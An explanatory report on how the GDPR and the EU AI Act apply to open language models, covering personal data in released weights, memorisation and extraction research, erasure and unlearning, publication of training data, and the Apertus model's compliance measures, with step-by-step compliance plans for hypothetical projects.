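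The rule on pseudonymised data has a similar limit. A hospital could replace patients' names with codes and give the records to a research group that has no means of identifying anyone. If the group then published the records, some readers might recognise a patient, and the data would be personal again for those readers.

### The dispute over Article 88bis

The organisation noyb objects to Article 88bis because it reads the article as an automatic presumption in favour of AI companies. It adds that the Council's safeguards only repeat existing duties. In its view, the main winners would be American companies that have collected data on Europeans for decades, while most European firms have neither the data nor the money to compete.

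Cornelißen disagrees about the presumption. He argues that developers would still have to carry out the balancing test, because the proposed article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains it. This seems the better reading of the text as he describes it. noyb has a stronger case on the safeguards, and authorities might well find it harder to rule against a developer once the GDPR names AI training as a use of legitimate interest.

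Supporters argue that the package would lower costs and make the law more certain. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said that it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Some advocates of reform wanted the law itself to settle more questions. In June, while Article 88c was not under consideration, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's drafts left too much to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

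Legal certainty matters more to a small non-profit than to Meta, which can afford years of litigation, but Article 88bis would give the Ghent group only a little of it. The group would still have to write the three-step assessment, publish a notice, minimise its data and carry out an impact assessment. noyb's point about who benefits also has some force. A company with billions of private posts might gain a new source of training data, whereas an open project that crawls public pages would mostly get confirmation of what the EDPB already accepts.

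Neither side's reading will be authoritative until there is a final text and, probably, a judgment on it. Under the current law, the most useful ruling would be from the Court of Justice on whether its reasoning about search engines also covers AI training and, if so, whether it still applies when the developer publishes the weights. A project that starts its crawl this winter has to plan for the existing Article 9, because even a quick agreement in 2027 would come after the project had collected its data.

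## Whether released weights hold personal data, and what people can demand

If a model's weights contain someone's phone number, a project that publishes the model publishes the number too. Uploading, hosting, downloading and fine-tuning the model would then count as processing personal data. A firm that copied Heron, the Ghent non-profit's imaginary model, to its own server would need a legal basis even before anyone used it, and the owner of the phone number could send the firm an erasure request. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training text and the model's output about people, but nobody needs a legal basis just to keep the file.

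### The Hamburg view

The best-known defence of the second position is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI). Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called its conclusion controversial.

The authority's argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text before training. The name "Mia Müller" becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's numbers to reflect which tokens tend to follow which, and the model does not store the name itself. "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make "Mühe", the German for effort). In the authority's view, that is a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification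 numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them.

The HmbBfDI concludes that storing a model is not processing of personal data. In its view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model inside it. It also concludes that training must comply with the GDPR, but that a breach during training does not make someone else's use of the model unlawful.

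The German digital industry association Bitkom takes a similar view. Its *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) stresses that models are not databases and that training is meant to capture patterns.

The token argument is flawed because it would also mean that an ordinary text file can't hold personal data. A text file consists of numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter refers to anybody, but the information is in their order. If a model's weights make it continue a woman's name with her phone number, they contain that information in some form, even if nobody can point to where. The Munich court reasoned in much the same way about song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

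Hamburg's argument about effort is better. Under the Court's case law, data is personal only if somebody can identify the person by means that are not illegal and do not take disproportionate time, cost or labour. The HmbBfDI considers extraction attacks too demanding for ordinary users and possibly illegal in Germany. An attacker also needs the original training text to check whether the model has reproduced a real detail or invented one, and most developers keep that text secret. This was a reasonable point about a closed chatbot in 2024, but it fails for a fully open model because the developer has published the training text.

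Other German authorities disagree with Hamburg:

- Baden-Württemberg's authority takes the view that a person may be identifiable even when numbers encode the data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.
- The federal authority, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word from their training data.
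- Two members of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, concluded that personal data can be extracted from large models, although the link to a person exists inside the model only in abstract form.

The digital policy association D64 (2025) goes further, arguing that authorities must treat every such model as processing personal data, because providers cannot convincingly show that people cannot be identified.

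### The EDPB's anonymity test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects both general rules. A model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and authorities have to decide case by case. Some models plainly fail, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. For the rest, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training text directly from the model
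- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

Both tests take account of all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They also apply to every person in the training text, so a model that reveals one person's home address is not anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

In July 2026, the EDPB added detail in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which sets three criteria for anonymous data. The data must not allow anyone to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or draw certain inferences about individuals. Language models rarely contain separate records, so the third criterion matters most for them.

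An inference about a person counts toward finding that a model holds personal data only if it depends on that person's data. The draft describes a way to check this for someone such as John Smith, by comparing the model with a second one trained the same way on the same data, but with everything about him removed. If both models support the same conclusion about him, such as that he probably speaks English because he lives in Leeds, the conclusion comes from general knowledge. If only the original model produces his phone number, the number came from his data.

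A developer cannot retrain a frontier model once for every person in its training data, but can insert invented people into the training text and test what the model has memorized about them. The EDPB also expects tests against the main known attacks, including membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether somebody's data was in the training set. Passing these tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. If the documentation does not convince the authority, the authority may find that the controller has failed to demonstrate compliance, even if the weights contain no personal data.

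### Why open weights make the test harder

Query limits, output filters and account bans do not protect a downloaded copy. The EDPB therefore allows authorities to expect different levels of testing depending on whether only employees can use a model or it is public, since unknown people may attack a public model by unknown methods.

Suppose a model completes somebody's address correctly once in 200 attempts. One question will almost certainly fail. But if p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

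1 − (1 − p)^n,

which for p = 0.005 and n = 1,000 is about 99%. Anyone with the weights can make 1,000 attempts without asking permission. They can also read off the probability that the model assigns to each token, which many closed services hide.

The attacker still has to recognise the right answer. In one example in the EDPB's draft, an attacker infers the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation but gets only one right with significant confidence, and cannot tell which, so the technique does not identify anyone. If the training set is published, the attacker can search it for the answer.

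A licence that bans extraction adds little protection, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. Contract terms can only complement technical measures. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to extract the data. It lists journalists, neighbours, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies among those a controller may have to consider.

The risk of identification also grows over time, as attacks improve and more background information becomes available. According to the draft, AI agents will probably make both easier to use. If the likelihood of identification stops being insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again, and nobody can recall open weights that have already been released.

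An open project that trained on ordinary web text should therefore assume that its weights contain some personal data, unless it has strong evidence otherwise. This is a cautious reading of guidance that does not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice could still accept the Hamburg data protection authority's view that language models do not store personal data.

### EDPS v SRB

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the key to those codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) held that the SRB should have told the commenters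 that Deloitte was a recipient.

The Court accepted that coded data need not be personal for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone. But it assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's perspective at the time of collection. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, had argued for a similar approach a year earlier. It argued that whether a language model holds personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who has access to the output. Heron might then hold personal data for a journalist who knows which names to try, but not for a company that uses it only to sort invoices.

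The ruling is less helpful to the project that publishes the weights. The EDPB reads it to mean that data is personal for the purposes of a transfer if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it on and nobody can rule out that the recipient has the means to identify someone. The data is then indirectly personal for the sender too. A public download page makes the weights available to anyone, including the people best able to extract personal data from them. The invoice company's argument would fail for the same reason if it published its own fine-tuned version.

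Deloitte could not identify the authors without a key that someone else held. A memorised sentence with a full name and address can identify a person without a key, so the ruling is more useful for coded or fragmentary data.

The European Commission wanted to write its reading of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS expressed significant concern about this in February 2026. The Council's October position leaves the definition's wording unchanged, as Cornelißen reports, and deals with coded data in a separate article.

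### How much models memorise

Researchers usually test memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training text and checking whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) used this method and estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training set. Memorisation rose steadily with model size, the number of times a passage appeared in the training text, and prompt length.

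A prompt taken from the training text makes extraction easier than it would be for most attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead gave open models short, unrelated prompts in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which the EDPB cites in its opinion. Roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the models' output was copied from large collections of web text. This weakens Hamburg's claim that reproduction typically requires a targeted attack on a fine-tuned model.

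More recent work shows how uneven memorisation is. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely models were to continue a passage from a book with its exact next 50 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing each of the 50-token passages that together covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure for an older Llama model of similar size was about 4%, so size alone does not explain the result. The models had memorised little of most other books.

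A private person's address probably appears on only a few pages, so it is more like an obscure book than like Harry Potter. *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), is the most useful experiment for such cases. They trained matched pairs of open models, at sizes of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text with added material, including biographies. This is close to the comparison between A(D) and A(D′) in the EDPB's draft, although the researchers added a whole set of texts at once.

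*Hubble* found that memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training set. A password that appeared once in 100 billion tokens was memorized more strongly than one that appeared once in 500 billion. Models also forgot inserted text that appeared only early in training. A project can therefore reduce the risk by removing duplicates, training on more text and placing riskier sources early.

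A model's capacity limits how much of its training data it can store. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for Heron, its 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes. Its training set has 4 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a hundredth of a bit per token, so Heron cannot be a compressed copy of its training set. But a nine-digit phone number takes only about 30 bits, so Heron could hold hundreds of millions of them if it stored nothing else.

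None of these experiments covered a model with trillions of parameters. The results suggest that a larger model memorises more, but that a larger training set works against this by making each rare detail less prominent. Outsiders can measure the net effect in a fully open model, but for most open-weight models only the developer can check the output against the complete training set.

### Requests before training

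People's rights are easiest to respect while their data is still ordinary text. Suppose a woman in Bruges learns that Heron's crawl includes a forum thread with her old address. She can ask the non-profit for a copy of the data it holds about her. If she supplies the page's URL and her username, it can search for the thread and correct or delete the text.

If she objects to the processing, the non-profit must stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. She also has a separate right to erasure, for example if her objection succeeds or if the non-profit had no legal basis for using the data. For scientific research, the GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure that would seriously impair the work.

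A project can offer more than the law requires. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to act. It also suggests erasing data on request even if none of the legal grounds for erasure applies. These measures count in the project's favour in the balancing test.

The woman has to know about the crawl, though, and few people check whether a non-profit in another city has copied an old forum. An opt-out list lets people name pages or accounts in advance, but the list also contains personal data that the project has to protect.

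### Requests after release

Suppose the woman discovers the problem a year later, when a chatbot built on Heron prints her address. The table shows what the non-profit can do about each request.

| Request | Stored training text | Next version of Heron | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Search it and send her what it finds | Tell her whether it will use the data | Cannot see what others hold or do |
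| Correction | Correct or remove the passage | Train on the corrected text | Cannot change them |
| Objection | Stop using the passage | Leave it out | Can ask users to switch to the new version |
| Erasure | Delete the passage | Leave it out | Can tell known recipients and publish a notice |

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A project with anonymous downloads has no list of recipients, so it can do little more than post a notice on the model's page.

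In Hamburg's view, the woman has no claim concerning the weights and would have to go to whoever operates the chatbot. That makes sense when OpenAI both trains the model and runs the service. An open model may have hundreds of operators, however, and removing her address from one chatbot doesn't remove it from the others. If the weights contain her address, she can also complain to the non-profit, but it controls only its own copy.

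False information is harder to correct. If Heron generates a false statement that she has a conviction, the training text may contain nothing to fix. The operator can block the sentence in its own chatbot, but according to federal guidance summarised in Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), information in the model takes the form of statistical patterns, which are difficult to identify, change or remove.

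The non-profit could also publish an output filter for operators to install. It could safely share one that blocks everything that looks like a Belgian phone number, but a filter that lists the numbers of people who have complained would expose them. Scrambling each number with a standard one-way function (a hash) would not help much, because a computer can quickly hash all billion nine-digit numbers and see which ones match.

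### How well unlearning works

Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The sure way to do this is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Retraining Heron would take about 95,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at half its peak speed. The non-profit could afford to do that once a year for a new version, but not for each deletion request.

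Methods that need less compute continue training briefly to push the model away from the text it should forget, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The model then usually stops producing the text, but the information may still be in the weights and only be harder to extract.

Two experiments are particularly relevant to open weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the rest. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) simply stored the weights at lower precision, as people routinely do to run a model on a smaller computer. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness had on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge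 before this change and 83% at 4-bit precision.

A user could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. If the original weights are already public, anyone can also ask both versions the same questions, and the answers that changed may reveal what the project tried to remove.

In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB accepts that deleting data from a trained model is hard. For sensitive data, it mentions unlearning as a possible alternative to output filters, if unlearning can one day guarantee deletion. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the admission but criticises the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect this difficulty. The criticism is stronger for open projects than for closed ones, since an open project cannot make anyone use a filter.

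Unlearning might still help before release, when no unaltered copy is in circulation, but the project would have to test the unlearned model after fine-tuning and at low precision. To show that unlearning works well enough for erasure requests, researchers would need to find that an unlearned model is no different from one retrained without the data under attacks like these. For now, leaving data out of the training set is much more reliable.

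### Using a model that somebody else trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for its training data, the national authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB then considers three situations.

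**The developer uses the model itself, and personal data remains in it.** Whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful depends on the case. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for that use, the breach counts against it in the balancing test. An order to delete the data would also prevent its further use.

If another organisation uses a model that still contains personal data, that organisation is responsible for its own processing. It must carry out an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The check can be less detailed if the planned use poses little risk to the people in the training data.

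**If the model is anonymous**, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the original breach does not affect later users. If those users enter personal data, the GDPR covers that data as usual. Asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough.

The second situation is the realistic one for most people who build on open models. A small company that wants to use Heron for customer service can read the non-profit's list of sources, its impact assessment and its memorisation tests. If the company instead uses an open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data secret, it can do little more than search for rulings against the developer and record the search. The EDPB also considers filters and access limits that a later user cannot bypass, but these help only if the company rents a closed model.

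*Data Protection and Large Language Models* points out that organisations with the expertise can modify open models more freely than commercial ones. They can add their own filter or fine-tune the model to refuse requests for private details. This reduces the risk in their own product, but they cannot fix the original training.

Hamburg's data protection authority would let the company use the model whatever the developer did. Italian law may be much stricter, because a provision that the EDPB mentions in a footnote bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, whether a company may use the same weights could therefore depend on whether it is in Hamburg or Milan.

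### Publishing the training text

A public training set lets researchers measure memorisation and gives later users evidence that the developer collected the data lawfully. It also exposes people's personal data, including text that the original website has since deleted.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, by Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), illustrates both effects. It examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion links to images with captions, and found identity documents and more than 800 job applications that could be traced to real people. People outside the project could discover this only because the collection was public, but anyone else who downloaded it could have found the same documents.

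The non-profit may need to copy a forum thread to train Heron, but under the GDPR it has to justify separately any republication of the thread under the writers' usernames. It has to show that republishing is necessary for a distinct purpose, such as letting others reproduce the research, and that less intrusive forms of openness would not be enough.

The non-profit could share the data in less intrusive ways. It could publish the page addresses, the filtering code and the exact order of the training data, so that others could rebuild most of the set from the web. Pages that their owners had deleted would drop out, so the copy would not be exact. It could also let vetted researchers use the full text on its own servers. BigScience offered a public search tool for the corpus behind its BLOOM model, which showed short extracts instead of complete documents. A search tool has risks too, because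 a stalker can search for a person's name as easily as that person can.

BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published The Stack, a large collection of program code. Programmers could ask for their code to be removed. BigCode leaves that code out of later versions, and users agree to move to the newest usable version. The agreement cannot force anyone to delete an old copy, but it gives users a clear duty to update and a version without the removed code.

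The case for publishing everything is strongest for sources that contain little private information, such as statutes, public-domain books and openly licensed encyclopaedias. It is weakest for forums and personal blogs, where publication exposes the same people who would benefit from being able to check the text. Heron's developers could release the first group in full and keep the second on their own servers, with a public list of sources and a way for people to ask what the unreleased text contains about them.

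## How open projects can comply in practice

Apertus, the Swiss public model, is the best-documented attempt to build a large open model around these rules. The team released 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions in September 2025, a month after the AI Act's duties for GPAI models began. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the team built the model, and the code is public, so other projects can copy the method and outsiders can check it for gaps. Training the larger version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third below the systemic-risk threshold.

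Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that supports the project, said the team developed Apertus with "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the AI Act's transparency duties. This describes the team's aims but doesn't establish whether an EU authority would find that the team complied with the GDPR.

### What the Apertus team removed

The team built its training set from existing public datasets. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, and the rest included Wikipedia, translated parliamentary debates, mathematics and permissively licensed code.

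The Apertus team then applied websites' current opt-outs to old crawls. It selected the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text. In January 2025 it fetched the robots.txt file of each site still reachable. If a site blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, or all crawlers, the team removed its text from every crawl since 2013. So if a newspaper had blocked only OpenAI's crawler in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015, which is presumably what the newspaper wanted.

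The method misses some opt-outs. The team did not check smaller sites, and it kept the text of sites whose robots.txt file was unavailable. An opt-out made in March 2025 came too late to be counted. The filter also did not cover opt-outs written in ordinary language in a site's terms of use, though a court might now treat these as machine-readable.

The filter for personal data was much weaker. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers but left in names, home addresses and phone numbers. The Swiss team did not apply it to mathematics and code because the search patterns produced too many false matches there. The Allen Institute for AI had also masked phone numbers in its earlier Dolma dataset, so a stricter filter was feasible.

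A separate program scored text for toxicity in nine languages, and the team removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each. This filter removes little of the sensitive data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR, because a polite post about a colleague's depression is not toxic. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, which came out after Apertus, recommend more than this kind of filtering.

| Step | What the team did | Data lost |
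|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Removed sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 | About 8% of English tokens and 4% in other languages |
| Personal data | Replaced three kinds of identifier | No whole documents |
| Toxicity | Removed the highest-scoring documents in nine languages | 5% of documents in each |
| Quality | Kept the best third of the main filtered web sets, later the best tenth | 67% to 90% |
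| Goldfish objective | Left some tokens out of the scoring during training | About 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens |

The quality filter removed far more text than all the compliance filters combined. Any developer of a good model discards most web text for quality reasons, even without legal requirements.

### The Goldfish objective

Filtering cannot catch everything, so the team also changed how the model learned. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token, so the model can recite a passage after seeing it enough times. In 2024, Hans and colleagues proposed the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the scoring to prevent this.

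Here is a short example that treats each word as a token and skips two of the twelve:

```
Text:    The night porter keeps the spare key under the blue flower pot
Scored:  The night porter keeps the  ____ key under the blue  ____  pot
```

The model still uses "spare" as context when it predicts "key", but training doesn't correct its prediction of "spare" itself. If somebody later prompts it with "The night porter keeps the", it has to predict the next word from general patterns of English. It may well produce "master", and the text that follows is then likely to differ from the original.

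In mathematical terms, the model minimises

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens),

where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of scored tokens. Apertus skipped about one token in 50.

The gaps have to fall in the same places whenever a passage recurs, or the model would learn the missing words from another copy. To decide whether to skip a token, the software computes a hash, a kind of numerical fingerprint, from the 50 tokens before it, so identical passages get the same gaps.

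A 500-token passage contains about ten gaps. If the model guessed each one correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts. But a five-token phone number has about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of containing no gaps. The Goldfish objective is therefore a better defence against copying a song or a news article than against revealing somebody's phone number.

### How much Apertus memorised

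To test the method, the team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, to the training text between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the model the start of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, a score that measures how much of the original appears in the output in the same order. Passages the model had never seen scored 0.178 rather than zero because any two English texts share some words. Passages it had seen 128 times scored only slightly higher, at 0.188.

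The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 passages that scored 0.7 or higher, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these with different line breaks or spacing. A single changed token alters the hash and therefore which tokens the objective skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Popular song lyrics circulate in the same way, and lyrics were the subject of GEMA's case against OpenAI. A project that uses the Goldfish objective still needs to remove near-duplicates.

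Passages added during the first 9 trillion tokens of training also seemed to leave stronger traces than later ones. This conflicts with the Hubble experiment, in which models forgot text that appeared only early in training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two groups of passages may have differed in difficulty. While the conflict remains unresolved, placing risky sources early in training is a doubtful safeguard.

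All these tests used passages from books, so they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could extract a private person's details. The EDPB's anonymity test requires a developer to check this.

### Scores beside comparable models

The table gives percentages from the Apertus team's own tests of models trained to follow instructions. OLMo 2 is fully open, while the Llama and Qwen models are only open-weight.

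| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

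Apertus does best in languages other than English, which received the most effort from its designers and supplied about 40% of its pretraining text. Even in those languages, it trails the two open-weight models of its size. Before instruction training, the gap was smaller on basic language understanding, where Apertus averaged 67.5% and Llama 3.1 70B 67.3%.

The team measured how one compliance step, filtering instruction data by licence, affected test scores. It trained an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint on a public instruction set with and without the parts whose licences do not allow both redistribution and commercial use. It reported that the filter lowered the average score by 5.8%, but the averages it quotes are identical to the scores on one of the tests, for social bias. The 13 scores it lists average 0.466 without the filter and 0.435 with it, a fall of about 7%.

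The whole fall came from two versions of the MMLU knowledge test. On the stricter one, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.253. Excluding the data evidently hurt MMLU performance a lot but had very little effect on the other 11 scores, which averaged 0.46 both times.

### The missing filter and version 1.5

Under the original use policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, anyone who ran the model was an independent controller of the personal data in it. The Swiss National AI Institute was to publish a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received, and advised users to download it every six months and apply it to the model's output.

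In July 2026, ten months after release, the model's Hugging Face page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, still carried the notice "Currently no output filter is provided." Perhaps nobody had made a valid request, and the filter file would have been empty. Even so, a project that relies on such a filter should publish a working version with a test entry at release, so that operators can install it before they need it. It should also use something safer than plain hashes, which give phone numbers little protection.

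Version 1.5 came out in July 2026 and can process images and audio, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reported 17 trillion tokens of text in the EU's template for the training summary. If that is the total for the 70-billion-parameter model, the text accounts for about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The team also has to count the compute for training on images and audio, and for reinforcement learning, which the first version did not use. Faces and voices are personal data too, and a search for email addresses does not find them.

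People who want the new weights must log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions. That can be compatible with the open-source exemption, provided the developer uses the login data only for security.

The project also changed how it describes itself. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's website, *APERTVS.ai*, advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the heading on its new site, *Apertus*, was "Responsible at Scale", and the text beneath it no longer mentioned the Act. The new wording is more prudent because an authority or court, rather than the developer, decides whether a project has complied.

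*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads, but that weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness. In September the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. According to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real use.

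### Other routes

A project can avoid most copyright disputes by training only on public-domain or openly licensed text. Two collections make this possible at a modest scale. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages.

The Common Pile team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size and similar compute. The result is respectable, but those Llama models date from 2023. The supply of text is also limited. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did, would have to go through Common Corpus more than seven times.

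Open licences do not solve the privacy problem. The Common Pile includes public chat logs and discussions among programmers, which contain many names. The writers may have allowed copying, but a licence is not consent under the GDPR, and it does not cover the other people they wrote about.

The Allen Institute trains OLMo mainly on filtered web text and publishes that text. Its Dolma 3 collection, from November 2025, contains about 9 trillion tokens. Researchers can search the data behind a particular answer, which is the strongest form of transparency in use. Apertus instead releases code to rebuild its training set from already public datasets, which is easier to justify under the GDPR.

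BLOOM, released in 2022, is the earlier example of community governance. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the workshop that built it. Volunteers chose and documented the sources of about 62% of the text, language by language, and the rest came from a web crawl. A working group also designed a system in which libraries and archives would keep control of their own collections. But BigScience was never a legal entity, and the workshop ended in 2022. People who want data removed today can't send a request to BigScience, so a community project needs an organisation that will still exist after training to handle such requests.

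| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, longer version | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 |

Comma falls just below the Commission's indicative test for a GPAI model, so its developers would probably have no duties under the AI Act's GPAI rules. All the others would meet the test if released today, but none reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

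OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and spreads the work across 20 organisations. The EU pays €20.6 million of its €37.4 million budget. Unlike BigScience, it has had a formal coordinator from the start.

### A plan for a project below the threshold

Suppose a group in Utrecht wants to build Linnet, a dense model with 50 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The group works with two universities and a public computing centre, and it plans to publish the weights for free under Apache 2.0. It could proceed in this order:

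1. Found a legal entity and write down who decides about data, copyright and release. The universities that help choose sources sign a joint-controller agreement, and the computing centre signs a processor contract.
2. Open a compute ledger. The plan leaves 4 × 10^24 FLOP for synthetic text, fine-tuning and later updates before Linnet becomes a systemic-risk model, and one named person keeps the running total.
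3. Before downloading anything, write the legitimate-interest assessment and the data protection impact assessment. If a university relies on a public task instead, record which law gives it that task.
4. Build a source register. For each dataset, enter the version, maker, licence, collection dates and treatment of opt-outs. The copyright policy and the training summary both draw on it.
5. Filter the text and keep a log of how much each step removed. Fetch robots.txt files shortly before training, and check small sites too. Mask phone numbers, and leave out health forums and sites for children.
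6. Publish a privacy notice with a searchable list of domains, then wait, for example, eight weeks. Enter objections in a request register and the affected pages in an exclusion list.
7. Train with near-duplicates removed and the Goldfish objective switched on. Add invented people with invented phone numbers at known frequencies, and record them in the training log.
8. Try to extract those numbers, and real ones, from the finished model. Repeat the attempt after fine-tuning and at low numerical precision. Write a memorisation report and a signed release decision.
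9. Release the weights with instructions for use, the training summary, the copyright policy and a contact address.
10. Answer requests within a month, post notices about corrections, and apply the exclusion list to the next version. If training continues, keep the training summary up to date.

The AI Act strictly requires only two of these documents, the copyright policy and the training summary, because Linnet qualifies for the open-source exemption. The GDPR accounts for most of the others, so a team that budgets only for the AI Act will miss the larger part of the work.

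The first six steps take place before training, when removing a forum for teenagers still only means deleting some files.

### What a systemic-risk project must add

A consortium of three universities and a company builds Osprey, a dense model with 200 billion parameters. Training it on 25 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The consortium follows the same ten steps, but the open-source exemption does not apply to Osprey, and the first deadline comes much earlier than Linnet's.

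Say the consortium wins its computing time on 1 February 2027, with an approved plan that implies 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it follows the Code of Practice, its additional work looks like this:

| When | What Osprey adds | Document |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 February 2027 | Notifies the Commission and makes any argument that the model poses no systemic risk | Notification with the compute estimate |
| Within four weeks of notifying | Sets its risk tiers and safeguards | Safety and security framework |
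| Before training | Restricts access to the weights and stops publishing checkpoints | Register of stored weights and access rules |
| After training | Tests harmful versions of the model and brings in outside evaluators | Evaluation results |
| By release | Justifies the decision to publish | Model report |
| By release | Documents the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it | Two sets of technical documentation |
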